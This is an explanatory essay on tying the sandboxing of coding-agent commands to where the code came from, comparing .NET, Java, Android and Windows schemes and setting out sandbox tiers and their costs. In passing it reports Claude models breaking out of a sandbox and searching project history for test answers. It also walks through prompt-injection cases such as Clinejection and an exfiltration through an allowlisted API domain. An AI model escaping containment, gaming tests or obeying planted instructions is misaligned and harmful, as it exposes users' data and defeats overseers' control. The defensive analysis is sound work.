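# Matching the Isolation of Agent-Run Code to Where the Code Came From

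## What does it mean to contain code according to its origin?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer. When someone asks it to repair a program, it reads files, writes code, runs the code and reads the output. The code it runs comes from different sources. The operator, who runs the agent and has the authority to instruct it, wrote or approved some of it before the task began. The model writes some of it during the task. Some of it runs only because a stranger left text where the agent would read it.

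Containing code according to its origin means giving code from different sources different amounts of freedom on the machine. The operator's own build script might be allowed to use the network and stored passwords, while a command that traces back to a stranger's comment would run without access to either. Some products already use simple versions of this idea. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can reliably tell where a piece of code came from, and whether that origin is a good guide to the harm the code could do.

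### How an agent comes to run code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

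A model's context is all the text it uses to produce its next output. This text comes from very different people, and includes the operator's request and any web page or README file that a tool call has fetched. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions in a prompt and the data in it. The models only predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

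In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers removed it by passing data through a channel that the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no such channel. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone without those privileges can steer, and advises designers to limit the damage instead of waiting for a fix.

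Cline, an open-source coding agent, used an AI system to sort the issues that the public filed on its code repository. Khan showed in *Clinejection* that each issue's title went straight into the model's prompt, and that instructions in a title could get the agent to install a package the attacker chose. Willison (2026) pointed out that the project had allowed the agent to run shell commands whenever any user opened an issue. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, someone else filed an issue using the same trick on 27 January 2026, before Khan published, and an unauthorised release of Cline's package went out on 17 February and stayed up for about eight hours.

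One response is to have a person approve each command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of the requests they saw, and paid less attention the more of them they saw. In a later test with 1,053 paid testers, which Willison describes, the experimenters swapped one permission request per session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. (Anthropic's automated reviewer would have blocked 89% of those commands, which is far better but still leaves a gap.)

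The other response is containment, which means limiting what running code can reach and enforcing those limits outside the model. A contained program may be unable to open files outside one folder or send anything over the network, whatever the model or its user has agreed to. Containment comes in several strengths, from a process sandbox, which restricts a single program on a shared operating system, to a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Each fixed strength is called an isolation tier.

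### A tier for each origin

Assigning code to tiers by origin requires provenance, a record of who wrote a piece of text or code and what influenced it. The proposal sorts what an agent runs into three classes:

- Operator-written code: the operator wrote or approved it before the task began.
- Model-written code: the model produced it during the task.
- Injection-influenced code: an attacker's text shaped its content, or caused it to run at all.

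In the simplest version, each class of code gets its own isolation tier, with the loosest for the operator's code and the tightest for anything an attacker influenced. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that people add to agents, treats this as a choice of granularity, where a designer can give every skill its own sandbox, put a whole session in one, or vary the sandbox by level of trust. *AgentKernel* (2026) goes further, criticising existing sandboxes as mostly binary, with code either inside or outside, and proposing to compute a new list of permissions for every tool call from the agent's identity, the provenance of the inputs and the trustworthiness of the stored memories involved. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) asks only that agents which execute generated code get something stronger than a standard container, because containers share the host's kernel and one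 kernel flaw is enough for an escape.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into tiers by what they do rather than by where the code came from. Reading is in one tier, editing and testing inside an isolated workspace are in another, and network access, credentials and deployment are in a third. Under this scheme, publishing a package is high-risk no matter who wrote the command.

Containing code according to its origin is attractive because strong isolation can block useful work. In the user thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, people complain that the agent cannot run their tests because it has no network access to install the packages the tests need. The suggested remedy is to put the install command in the environment's setup script. The same command then runs as part of the operator's setup, which has network access.

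OpenAI designed that line on purpose. *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases for a Codex task in the cloud. The operator's setup runs first, with network access and any secrets the operator has configured. The harness then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the operator chooses otherwise. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a similar split. Its firewall covers only the processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and GitHub says it does not cover the operator's configured setup steps. These two-tier systems avoid the hard part of the proposal, which is tracing an influence through a model, because the harness only has to separate what it launched during setup from what the agent launched afterwards.

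Speed and convenience are also reasons to vary isolation by origin. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) observe that one agent task may install packages, run tests and execute snippets of generated code dozens of times a minute, so a startup delay of a few hundred milliseconds each time becomes noticeable. They also note that steps within a task need different permissions. For example, installing packages takes network access, which the test run that follows should not keep. A single strong sandbox for everything would be slow and would block legitimate work, while a single weak one would expose the machine to the worst code that runs in it. Tiers by origin are meant to reserve the slower, stricter sandboxes for more dangerous code. An operator has little reason to attack their own machine, a model makes mistakes, and an attacker is trying to do harm, so it seems natural to expect more trouble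 from a model's code than from an operator's, and the most from an attacker's.

### A failing test

Suppose the maintainer of an open-source project asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent first runs the project's build script, which the maintainer wrote. It then writes and runs a short script to reproduce the failure. Finally, it opens the public issue where users discussed the bug, finds a comment suggesting that a certain package will fix it, and runs the install command from the comment.

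So far each command fits a class. The build script is operator-written, the reproduction script is model-written, and the install command, if the commenter is an attacker, is injection-influenced. This last step is plausible. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns of a similar attack, in which an issue description gets Codex to run a script that leaks part of the project to an outsider's server.

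Most people who comment on bug reports are trying to help, but a harness cannot observe a commenter's intentions. A working system would therefore have to apply its tightest isolation tier to any text that an attacker could have written, which in an open-source project includes nearly all the discussion and much of the code.

The other two classes are harder to tell apart once outsiders have changed the code. Suppose an outside contributor edited the example's build script last spring, and the maintainer merged the change after a quick look. The script would still count as operator-written, because it sits in the maintainer's repository and the maintainer approved it. An attacker would want malicious code to have that status. Anthropic describes reports of a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's settings file define a startup command, which the harness ran before asking whether the user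 trusted the folder. Whoever had committed the file could run code on the machine of anyone who opened the project. Approving one exact version does not always help either. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports a flaw in four coding agents that let a repository's owner replace a plugin with malicious code even after users had pinned it to a particular version.

The origin of the reproduction script also depends on when the model wrote it. The commenters had no influence on the script if the model wrote it before opening the issue. If the model wrote it afterwards, a comment may have determined the input, the settings or which library to load, even though the model wrote every character. A commenter who says that the bug appears only with a particular library loaded has in effect added the line that loads it.

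### Who wrote it, and who had it run

Much of this confusion comes from the word "origin", which can mean two things for a piece of running code. It can mean authorship, which is who wrote the code, or influence, which is who caused it to run or to take the form it did. In the failing-test example, these are often different people.

| What runs | Who wrote it | Who influenced its running |
|---|---|---|
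| Build script, as first written | Maintainer | Maintainer, by setting the task |
| Build script, after the outside edit | Maintainer and contributor | Maintainer, by setting the task |
| Reproduction script, written before reading the issue | Model | Maintainer, by setting the task |
| Reproduction script, written after reading the issue | Model | Maintainer, and possibly a commenter |
| Install command from the comment | Commenter; strangers wrote the package it installs | Commenter |
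| Maintainer's release script, run because a comment recommended it | Maintainer | Commenter |

Sorting code by authorship alone handles the release script badly. The maintainer wrote all of it, so it would run in the loosest tier, with the credentials for publishing a release, even though a stranger would have chosen when it ran. Checking the file for tampering would find nothing. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated a related gap. They built a repository containing no malicious code and asked Claude Code only to get the project running. It hit an ordinary error and ran the documented setup command to fix it. That command fetched harmful code from elsewhere at run time, which gave an attacker control of the developer's machine. Inspecting the repository's files would have missed the harmful code, and so would a rule that examined only the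 command the agent typed.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, tracing attacks on agents to untrusted data that the agent reads and untrusted tools that it executes. For tools, the paper requires every component to do only what its documentation declares. For data, it requires, among other things, that every action be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user. Users can delegate this authority, so if a user tells the agent to follow a particular recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorised within that scope. In the example, the install command would be illegitimate if the maintainer had asked only for a fix, but legitimate if the maintainer had said to try whatever that commenter recommends, even though the code and its author are the same in both cases. The paper also finds that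 defences built for general agents mostly assume that tools are trustworthy, which leaves authorship unguarded even where the defence against influence is strong.

David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that once a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is entirely about influence. Applied strictly, it would take away the maintainer's agent's right to publish a release as soon as the agent opened the public issue. This would protect the release script from the commenter, but the agent would also lose that right when the comments were honest and the maintainer wanted the release.

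### Where the harm comes from

The three classes of code don't correspond one to one with kinds of danger, though part of their appeal is the feeling that they do. Anthropic sorts the dangers by source: an operator who misuses the agent, through malice or carelessness; a model that does something harmful nobody asked for; and an outside attacker. Code in a single class can pose more than one of these dangers, and the same danger can come from more than one class.

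Operator-written code can carry an outsider's attack, as the edited build script does. It can also do harm without an attacker, when the model runs it at the wrong time. Model-written code can go wrong because of the model. Anthropic has seen its Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. But model-written code can also do harm when the model faithfully carries out a careless request, such as one for a destructive command the operator did not understand. At Cline, the attacker's instructions succeeded because of the operator's mistake: the project had given shell access to an agent that read messages from the public.

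In an internal Anthropic security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code, and the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The employee entered the prompt and the model wrote the commands, so a harness that inferred the code's origin from the channel it came through would have found no sign of an outsider. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

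Those limits work without any knowledge of origin. Credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. If an operator could apply such limits to every command without stopping necessary work, origin labels would be of little use. The case for tiers therefore depends on the work the limits would stop, such as a build script that needs the network to fetch its packages or a release script that needs the publishing key.

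## What happened when earlier systems gave code its privileges by origin?

Software platforms gave code privileges by origin before AI agents existed. Java and Microsoft's .NET, two widely used programming platforms, once let administrators grant network or file access to one piece of code and refuse it to another in the same program, depending on where each came from. Both platforms later dropped the feature. Android and Windows still sort code by origin, in cruder ways.

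### Code Access Security in .NET

Operating systems have traditionally given a program the privileges of the person running it. Box, in *Security in .NET*, explains that Microsoft wanted a different approach in the early 2000s because programs had become collections of components from different organisations, many of them downloaded, and even a trusted user could not tell which were safe. Code Access Security (CAS) therefore granted privileges to code rather than to users, based on where the code came from. As Watkins and Lange (2002) note in *An Overview of Security in the .NET Framework*, one person could then run code at any number of trust levels, with a download confined even if the person's own account had access to everything.

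When the .NET runtime, the software that runs .NET programs, loaded an assembly (a compiled program or library), it collected evidence about the assembly's origin. Box lists seven built-in kinds of evidence. Four recorded where the runtime had loaded the file from: its full URL, its site (the host name in that URL), its zone and the application's own directory. The zone was a broad category such as the local computer, the intranet or the internet. Two others identified the author, one by a public key built into the assembly's name and the other by a publisher's certificate, which an outside authority issues after checking who the publisher is. The last was a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents.

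A security policy then assigned permissions based on this evidence. It consisted of code groups, each pairing a condition, such as "from the internet zone", with a set of permissions. An assembly that met several conditions received all the permissions attached to them. The enterprise, the machine, the user and the application each had a separate policy, and the runtime kept only the permissions that all of them granted. By default, code from the local disk could do anything the user could. Code from the internet could open only files that the user picked in a dialog box and connect only to the site it came from.

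Permissions for each assembly were not enough, because a restricted component could call a privileged one to act on its behalf. Microsoft called this a luring attack, and it is the same confused-deputy problem that David C describes in language models. The defence used the call stack, the list of functions in progress, each called by the one before it. Before doing something sensitive, a library demanded a permission, and the runtime walked back through the stack to check every caller. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Access Security* explains that the runtime refused access if any caller lacked the permission. CAS therefore took some account of who had caused an operation as well as who had written the code performing it.

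Some libraries needed to do things that their callers were not allowed to do. Box gives the example of looking up a network address, which requires calling the operating system's native code, something few callers should have the right to do. The library demanded only that its callers have permission to look up addresses. It then "asserted" its own right to call native code, so the stack walk checking for that right stopped at the library. Every assertion relied on the library author's judgment that no caller could misuse it.

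The policy caused problems for legitimate users. According to Microsoft's *Security Policy in the v4 CLR*, developers would finish a program, put it on a network share for colleagues, and find that nobody could run it, because code from the intranet received fewer permissions than code from the local disk. Attackers could avoid these limits by writing native code, which CAS did not restrict. InfoQ's *CAS Replaced* (2009) adds that copying a program from the share to the local disk changed its permissions, and that administrators had to recreate their policies for each version of .NET.

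Microsoft first exempted programs on network shares, treating them as if they came from the local computer. In .NET Framework 4 it turned the machine-wide policy off by default, so any program a user started directly ran with full trust. Software that loads other people's code, such as a web server, could still sandbox it, but was now supposed to choose the permissions itself instead of deriving them from evidence about the code.

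Microsoft later gave up on that sandbox as well. Its *How to*, a guide to running partly trusted code, now opens with a warning not to use CAS to enforce security boundaries "based on code origination", and says that the company will not patch escapes from it. CAS does not exist in .NET Core or in .NET 5 and later. On a page about technologies missing from newer versions, Microsoft explains that code could raise its own privileges in too many cases, and tells developers to use virtualisation, containers or user accounts.

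### Java's Security Manager

Java's first version had a much simpler scheme with two tiers, according to *JEP 411*, a formal proposal to change the platform (Mullan, 2021). Applets, small programs that a web browser downloaded, ran in a sandbox without access to files or the network, while code already on the machine could do anything. A component called the Security Manager enforced the difference. Java's developers then added signed applets, which could get the same access as local code.

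Java 1.2 replaced the two tiers with something closer to CAS. All code was untrusted by default, and a policy file granted specific permissions to code from specific places. As in .NET, the Security Manager checked all the code that had led to a sensitive operation.

Mullan gives several reasons why few people used this. A developer who only wanted to restrict which directory a program could read had to list every other permission the program needed, because the Security Manager rejected anything not on the list. When a library needed a permission, the application calling it usually had to have that permission too, even if the application had no use for it itself. The easiest solution was to grant every permission. The checks were also slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs run from the command line.

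Java 17 deprecated the Security Manager and warned developers that it would be removed, and JDK 24 disabled it permanently. Mullan and Buckley write in *JEP 486* that its use was "exceedingly rare", and most of the few applications that enabled it granted all permissions to their own code. Yet every developer who maintained Java's core libraries had to support it. More than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to work properly. Even getting the current time involved a privileged read of Java's time-zone file. Oracle (2024) cites the near absence of community feedback after the deprecation as further evidence that the Security Manager was obsolete.

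Some developers objected. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone argues that nearly all Java programs use open-source libraries, and that these should not get free access to everything the program can reach. With a good policy, a library that didn't need the network could not send data out, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would gain only the library's own permissions. Without the Security Manager, the library has all the permissions of the process. Firmstone concedes that working out the right permissions is hard and that Java's built-in policy software is "horribly slow". To address these problems, Firmstone offers a replacement for the software and a tool that drafts a policy by recording what a program does.

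Mullan and Buckley recommend sandboxing the whole program with containers or the operating system instead, but this does not fully answer Firmstone's objection. A container limits a process as a unit, so if the application needs the network, every library inside it gets network access too. The maintainers' stronger point is that hardly anyone was getting the benefit Firmstone describes. They base this on experience and the muted response to the deprecation, not on a survey, but the objectors offer no evidence of wide use either. Firmstone's tool also leaves a person to read the draft policy and remove permissions the library should not have, which is the kind of work most developers had already declined to do.

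### Why the fine-grained schemes failed

In both systems, trusted and untrusted code shared a process. The runtime and its libraries kept them apart, so a mistake in any privileged function could break the separation. For example, Microsoft's guide warns that if a host program and its sandboxed code load files from the same directory, the sandboxed code can get the host to load some of the sandboxed code with full trust.

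The stack walk also checked only functions still in progress, a gap that fixing individual bugs would not close. Suppose a restricted library returns a file name and finishes, and a trusted function then opens that file. The library is no longer on the stack, so every caller passes the check, even though the library chose the file. More broadly, Mullan and Buckley argue that most current threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager is poorly equipped to stop. By Mullan's count, it cannot address 19 of the 25 most dangerous issues on a 2020 industry list.

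Even with a perfect barrier, these policies would have been hard to administer. Whoever maintains a policy that lists dozens of permissions for each component has to know what every component does and update the policy whenever one changes. Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* describes the .NET features that let developers adjust permissions for their own code as poorly understood and sometimes a source of vulnerabilities. For example, code could easily override an instruction to deny a permission by asserting the same permission.

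Origin was also a poor guide to what code would do. Zone evidence recorded where a file was when the runtime loaded it, so copying the file changed its privileges. A signature is harder to remove, but it identifies only the holder of a key. Trustworthy authors can still write vulnerable code, and Mullan notes that the Security Manager was meant to guard against accidental flaws in local code as well as malice in remote code.

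Operating-system isolation solves the shared-process problem, and using fewer tiers makes a policy easier to administer. Neither makes origin better evidence.

### Android's app domains

Android uses both of those remedies. Each app runs in its own process, and the kernel restricts it through SELinux, a Linux security feature that assigns every process to a domain and blocks whatever that domain's rules do not allow. 8kSec, a security training firm, describes how Android chooses an app's domain. When a user installs an app, Android reads its signing certificate and looks up a matching tag. When the app starts, Android uses the tag and a few other facts to choose the domain, and applies it before any of the app's code runs.

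The rules published by the Android Open Source Project fit in one file. An app signed with the platform key, which device makers use for parts of the operating system, normally goes into a domain called `platform_app`. A preinstalled privileged app goes into `priv_app`, and any other ordinary app goes into a version of `untrusted_app`. A few named apps have their own domains. Users and app developers don't have to write any policy. The rules also depend partly on purpose. An isolated service, which is a process that runs with very few rights, gets a separate domain regardless of who signed the app.

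*Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2017), the design paper for this system, provides some evidence that the restrictions work. The project tested SELinux against real attacks on Android and real flaws in apps, and showed that it could confine them. This supports enforcement by the kernel, but it does not show that a signature is the right way to choose the rules.

A leaked key can make a signature worthless. *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (Schneier, 2022) reports that platform keys belonging to Samsung, LG, MediaTek and others leaked. According to a Google notice quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, any app signed with such a key could ask to run under the same highly privileged user ID as the core of Android. The malware would pass the signature check because it carried the manufacturer's real signature.

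### The Mark of the Web

Windows uses a weaker label for downloaded files. The Mark of the Web is a small tag, stored alongside a file's contents, that records that the file came from the internet. Other software reads the tag and responds to it, but the tag itself does not confine a program. SmartScreen, a Windows safety check, can warn the user before a marked program runs. Office by default blocks macros, which are small programs embedded in documents, in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that it does this because attackers commonly use macros to install malware and ransomware.

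Because the tag is separate from the contents, any program that makes new files from a marked one has to copy it across. Archive tools often fail to do this:

- Windows itself did not mark files extracted from a downloaded CAB archive, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows CAB File SmartScreen Bypass Vulnerability* (2025).
- The popular tool 7-Zip leaves extracted files unmarked under its default settings, as Cyber Security News' *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Lets Malicious Files Evade Windows SmartScreen* (2026) reports, so an attacker needs no flaw in the program.
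- A separate flaw in 7-Zip let a specially made archive replace the internet mark with a harmless one, according to a security notice, JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1169*.

Copying the mark everywhere also has a drawback. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-46652 Detail* lists the same failure in another archive tool, IZArc, but records the entry as disputed, partly because more marks mean more warnings, and people who see too many warnings stop heeding them. Claude Code's users seem to have reacted similarly to its permission requests.

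### Applying this to agents

A coding agent has one advantage over .NET and Java, which is that its harness normally starts each command as a separate process. The harness can therefore use the operating system to keep tiers apart, as both platforms' maintainers came to recommend. It can also manage with a few fixed tiers, as Android does. Codex already follows this pattern by separating its setup and agent phases, and GitHub does so by restricting automated jobs started by outsiders' pull requests.

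One of Microsoft's reasons for dropping its policy applies less well to agents. *Security Policy in the v4 CLR* treats running a program as a decision to trust it, which makes sense when someone double-clicks an icon. But an operator may not have considered most of the commands an agent runs, so there is more reason to restrict those commands than to restrict programs a person chose to start.

Labelling is harder for an agent, though. An archive tool copies files, so it is clear which outputs should carry the mark, even when the tool fails to add it. A signature covers exact bytes, so Android can check it at any time. But a model can read a stranger's comment and write a new script that follows the comment's advice without repeating a word of it. Even if the commenter had signed the comment, the signature would not match the script. The harness could truthfully sign the script as model-written,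 but that would leave out the commenter's part in it.

A model's context has no equivalent of the call stack either. The harness can record which texts the model has read, but not which of them led to a particular command. To be safe, it could mark everything the model produces after reading an outsider's text, but in the failing-test example even a routine run of the maintainer's own tests would then carry the mark.

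## How strong is each kind of isolation, and what does it cost?

To isolate code according to its origin, the harness needs labels that record where the code came from and several isolation tiers that differ enough in safety or overhead to make choosing between them worthwhile.

Engineers usually rank isolation tiers by how the code reaches the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine's files, memory and network. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests called system calls. A program that exploits a flaw in how the kernel handles a request may be able to take over the whole machine, so the stronger tiers put something between the code and the host's kernel.

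### No isolation

Without a sandbox, an agent's commands run with all the access of the user's own account. They can read the user's login keys, delete documents and send data anywhere, without exploiting any flaw. This approach needs no setup and doesn't slow the commands down, which helps explain why so many people use it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, and only 38% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. About half had never tried one. The survey was informal and reached a very technical group, a third of whom worked in security, so it may overstate how common sandboxes are among developers in general.

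### Process sandboxes and containers

A process sandbox runs code on the host's kernel, but the kernel refuses some of the code's requests. On Linux, Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Bubblewrap launches a program with a restricted view of the system, which can leave out most of the user's files. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a written policy inside the kernel. Containers such as Docker's combine similar Linux features with a packaged copy of the files a program needs.

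All of these depend on the host's kernel being sound. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let code escape from containers. One of them, Dirty Pipe, let an ordinary Linux user change data they were only supposed to read, and so gain more privileges. Wang and Zheng say their process sandbox, Sandlock, does not defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend virtual machines when hostile users share hardware. Prasakis agrees that containers are weaker than virtual machines but finds Seatbelt harder to rank, because its rank depends on which attacks the operator is worried about.

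Process sandboxes add little overhead. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. Redis, a database, ran as fast in Sandlock as outside it, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Network traffic is slower when Sandlock has to check each message against a list of hosts. A small exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this delay is tiny compared with the 100 milliseconds or more that an agent spends on each call to its model.

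### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, runs a second kernel as an ordinary program on the host. This program, Sentry, intercepts the code's system calls and handles them itself. A flaw in the corresponding part of Linux becomes much harder to exploit, because the code no longer sends its requests there directly. But Sentry still runs on the host's kernel, so someone who took it over would have only that kernel left to attack. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below a full virtual machine because of this dependence.

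How much gVisor slows code down depends on what the code does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that plain computation runs at full speed, but system calls pass through extra layers of software, so programs that do many small file or network operations slow down most. In Moore and Zenla's tests, a web-server benchmark took 220 milliseconds in gVisor and 15 in Docker, and compiling the Linux kernel was also much slower. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing product. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of a healthcare deployment, reports smaller slowdowns. Each new connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and file reads were 20% to 40% slower. These delays were minor compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the model took to respond, but they would matter more for an agent that compiles large projects.

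gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary software to work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding test cases both in gVisor and in a normal container. At first 85.2% passed in gVisor and 86.8% in the container. After the engineers had fixed the differences they found, gVisor's figure rose to 86.9%. Some failures came from system calls that gVisor lacked, and one bug kept a terminal program using almost an entire processor core. Others came from timing errors in the projects' own build scripts, which gVisor's slower system calls made more frequent.

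### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor shares the real hardware among the machines. Code that exploits a flaw in the machine's kernel controls only that machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that supplies the virtual devices. A microVM, such as one run by Firecracker, uses stripped-down versions of these parts so that there are fewer flaws to exploit.

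Isolation can still depend on the host's kernel. Moore and Zenla point out that Firecracker relies on KVM, which is part of Linux, and cite attacks that pass operations through it to the host. Capable models have sometimes escaped weakly configured sandboxes. Schneier (2026) relays a warning in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a model skilled at hacking.

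Virtual machines use more memory than containers and take longer to start. They can also be awkward to run in the cloud, where most rented servers are already virtual machines. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because microVMs would have required physical servers. According to Moore and Zenla, Amazon's physical servers start at more than $4 an hour, while its smallest virtual servers, which are far less powerful, cost less than a cent. Some cloud services avoid the problem by letting one virtual machine run inside another.

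### How long a sandbox takes to start

Published start-up times differ, partly because the sources measure different things. The table includes Kata Containers, which puts each container in its own virtual machine.

| Isolation | Wang and Zheng | Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | not tested |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail, a similar tool | about 30 ms | not tested |
| Docker container | about 300 ms | 572 ms |
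| gVisor | about 200 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | not listed | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | about 100 ms | 2,422 ms |

Reported startup times differ most for Firecracker. Moore and Zenla measured the time until a container was running, which they say is why their figure is higher than the one Firecracker's developers published for booting the virtual machine. Wang and Zheng's figure probably covers only the boot.

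These differences matter most to a harness that starts a new sandbox for every command. Over 200 commands, Sandlock's 6-millisecond startup adds up to just over a second, while Kata's 1.9-second startup adds up to more than six minutes. A harness that keeps one virtual machine open for the whole task has the 1.9-second delay only once, and it can start the machine in advance so that the task doesn't have to wait.

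Preparing the software inside a sandbox can take longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three Python packages and had no copy of them on the host. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot of a sandbox that already had one of the packages in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An operator can't prepare a snapshot with exactly the right packages for every task, since agents imported new packages after their first step in 31% of the 6,833 sessions studied. But on these numbers, good caching can save more time than switching from a virtual machine to a weaker sandbox.

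### The other settings in a tier

Besides the kernel boundary, a tier's settings include which files the code can read or change, where it can send data, which credentials it can use, and which of its changes persist after it finishes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) has a similar list and adds environment variables, the named values a program inherits when it starts, which often include passwords.

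Two sandboxes with the same kind of kernel boundary can allow very different amounts of harm, depending on their file and network rules. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* described a test of four sandboxes in which the testers told an agent to escape and steal planted secrets. Claude Code's built-in sandbox and TNG's own tool, OMAC, both rely on process isolation. Claude Code's sandbox stopped the agent from writing outside the project, but the agent could read a file of API keys (passwords for online services) and send the whole file to an outside server. OMAC blocked access to the file and filtered network traffic. TNG had an interest in OMAC doing well, and the result must depend heavily on configuration, because Anthropic describes the Claude Code sandbox as denying network access by default.

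Virtual machines vary in the same way. Prasakis's SideKernel runs the agent in a microVM but shares the current project folder with it, so the agent can immediately edit or delete anything in the folder. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) also uses a microVM but gives it only a copy of the project. The agent's changes come back as a list of edits, and a program outside the machine must approve each file before anything changes in the original. The machine has no network card, and its connections go through a proxy on the host. The proxy allows connections to approved destinations and holds any others for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow them.

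Both systems keep the agent's real API keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. The agent can then use a key for its intended service but can't read it. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that handle keys similarly and let the user choose folders, network destinations and keys separately.

Bundling these settings into a few fixed tiers makes them easier to manage but can combine them awkwardly. *Code as Agent Harness* puts temporary package installation in its middle tier and network access in its highest, yet most installations download something. A workable middle tier would need a narrow exception for package servers. Exceptions like this cause much of the trouble people have with sandboxes. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, the two most common complaints were getting the network to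 work and having to set up all their tools again.

### How Anthropic chose its three designs

Anthropic uses gVisor, a process sandbox and a virtual machine in three different products. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's May 2026 description of them and complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation.

The chatbot claude.ai runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the sandbox is meant to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers isolated from one another. Anthropic accepts that Claude can do less there because it has no access to the user's files.

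Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers could judge these requests, but approval fatigue set in within weeks. Users approved 93% of requests, and their attention faded. Experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

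Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, the agent can write to the project folder but has no network access by default. Commands that stay within these limits mostly run without a permission prompt, and prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures convenience, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts might improve safety indirectly, if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

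Claude Cowork is for general office work. Anthropic did not expect its users to be able to judge shell commands, so it chose a virtual machine whose limits are always on. The machine can access only the folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside it.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. Companies' security software also could not monitor activity inside the machine, so administrators had to rely on logs exported afterward.

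Anthropic's stated principle is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. The designs also depended on what each product had to do, since a server can discard its files after a session, unlike a developer's laptop. None of the three designs bases the choice of sandbox on who wrote or influenced a command.

Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get this process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no component that could make exceptions. A harness that assigned isolation tiers by the code's origin would need such a component, and attackers would have good reason to target it.

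### Data leaving through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine let its code contact only the internet domains on an allowlist. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside Anthropic then reported a way to get data out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because it checked only the destination domain, which was on the list.

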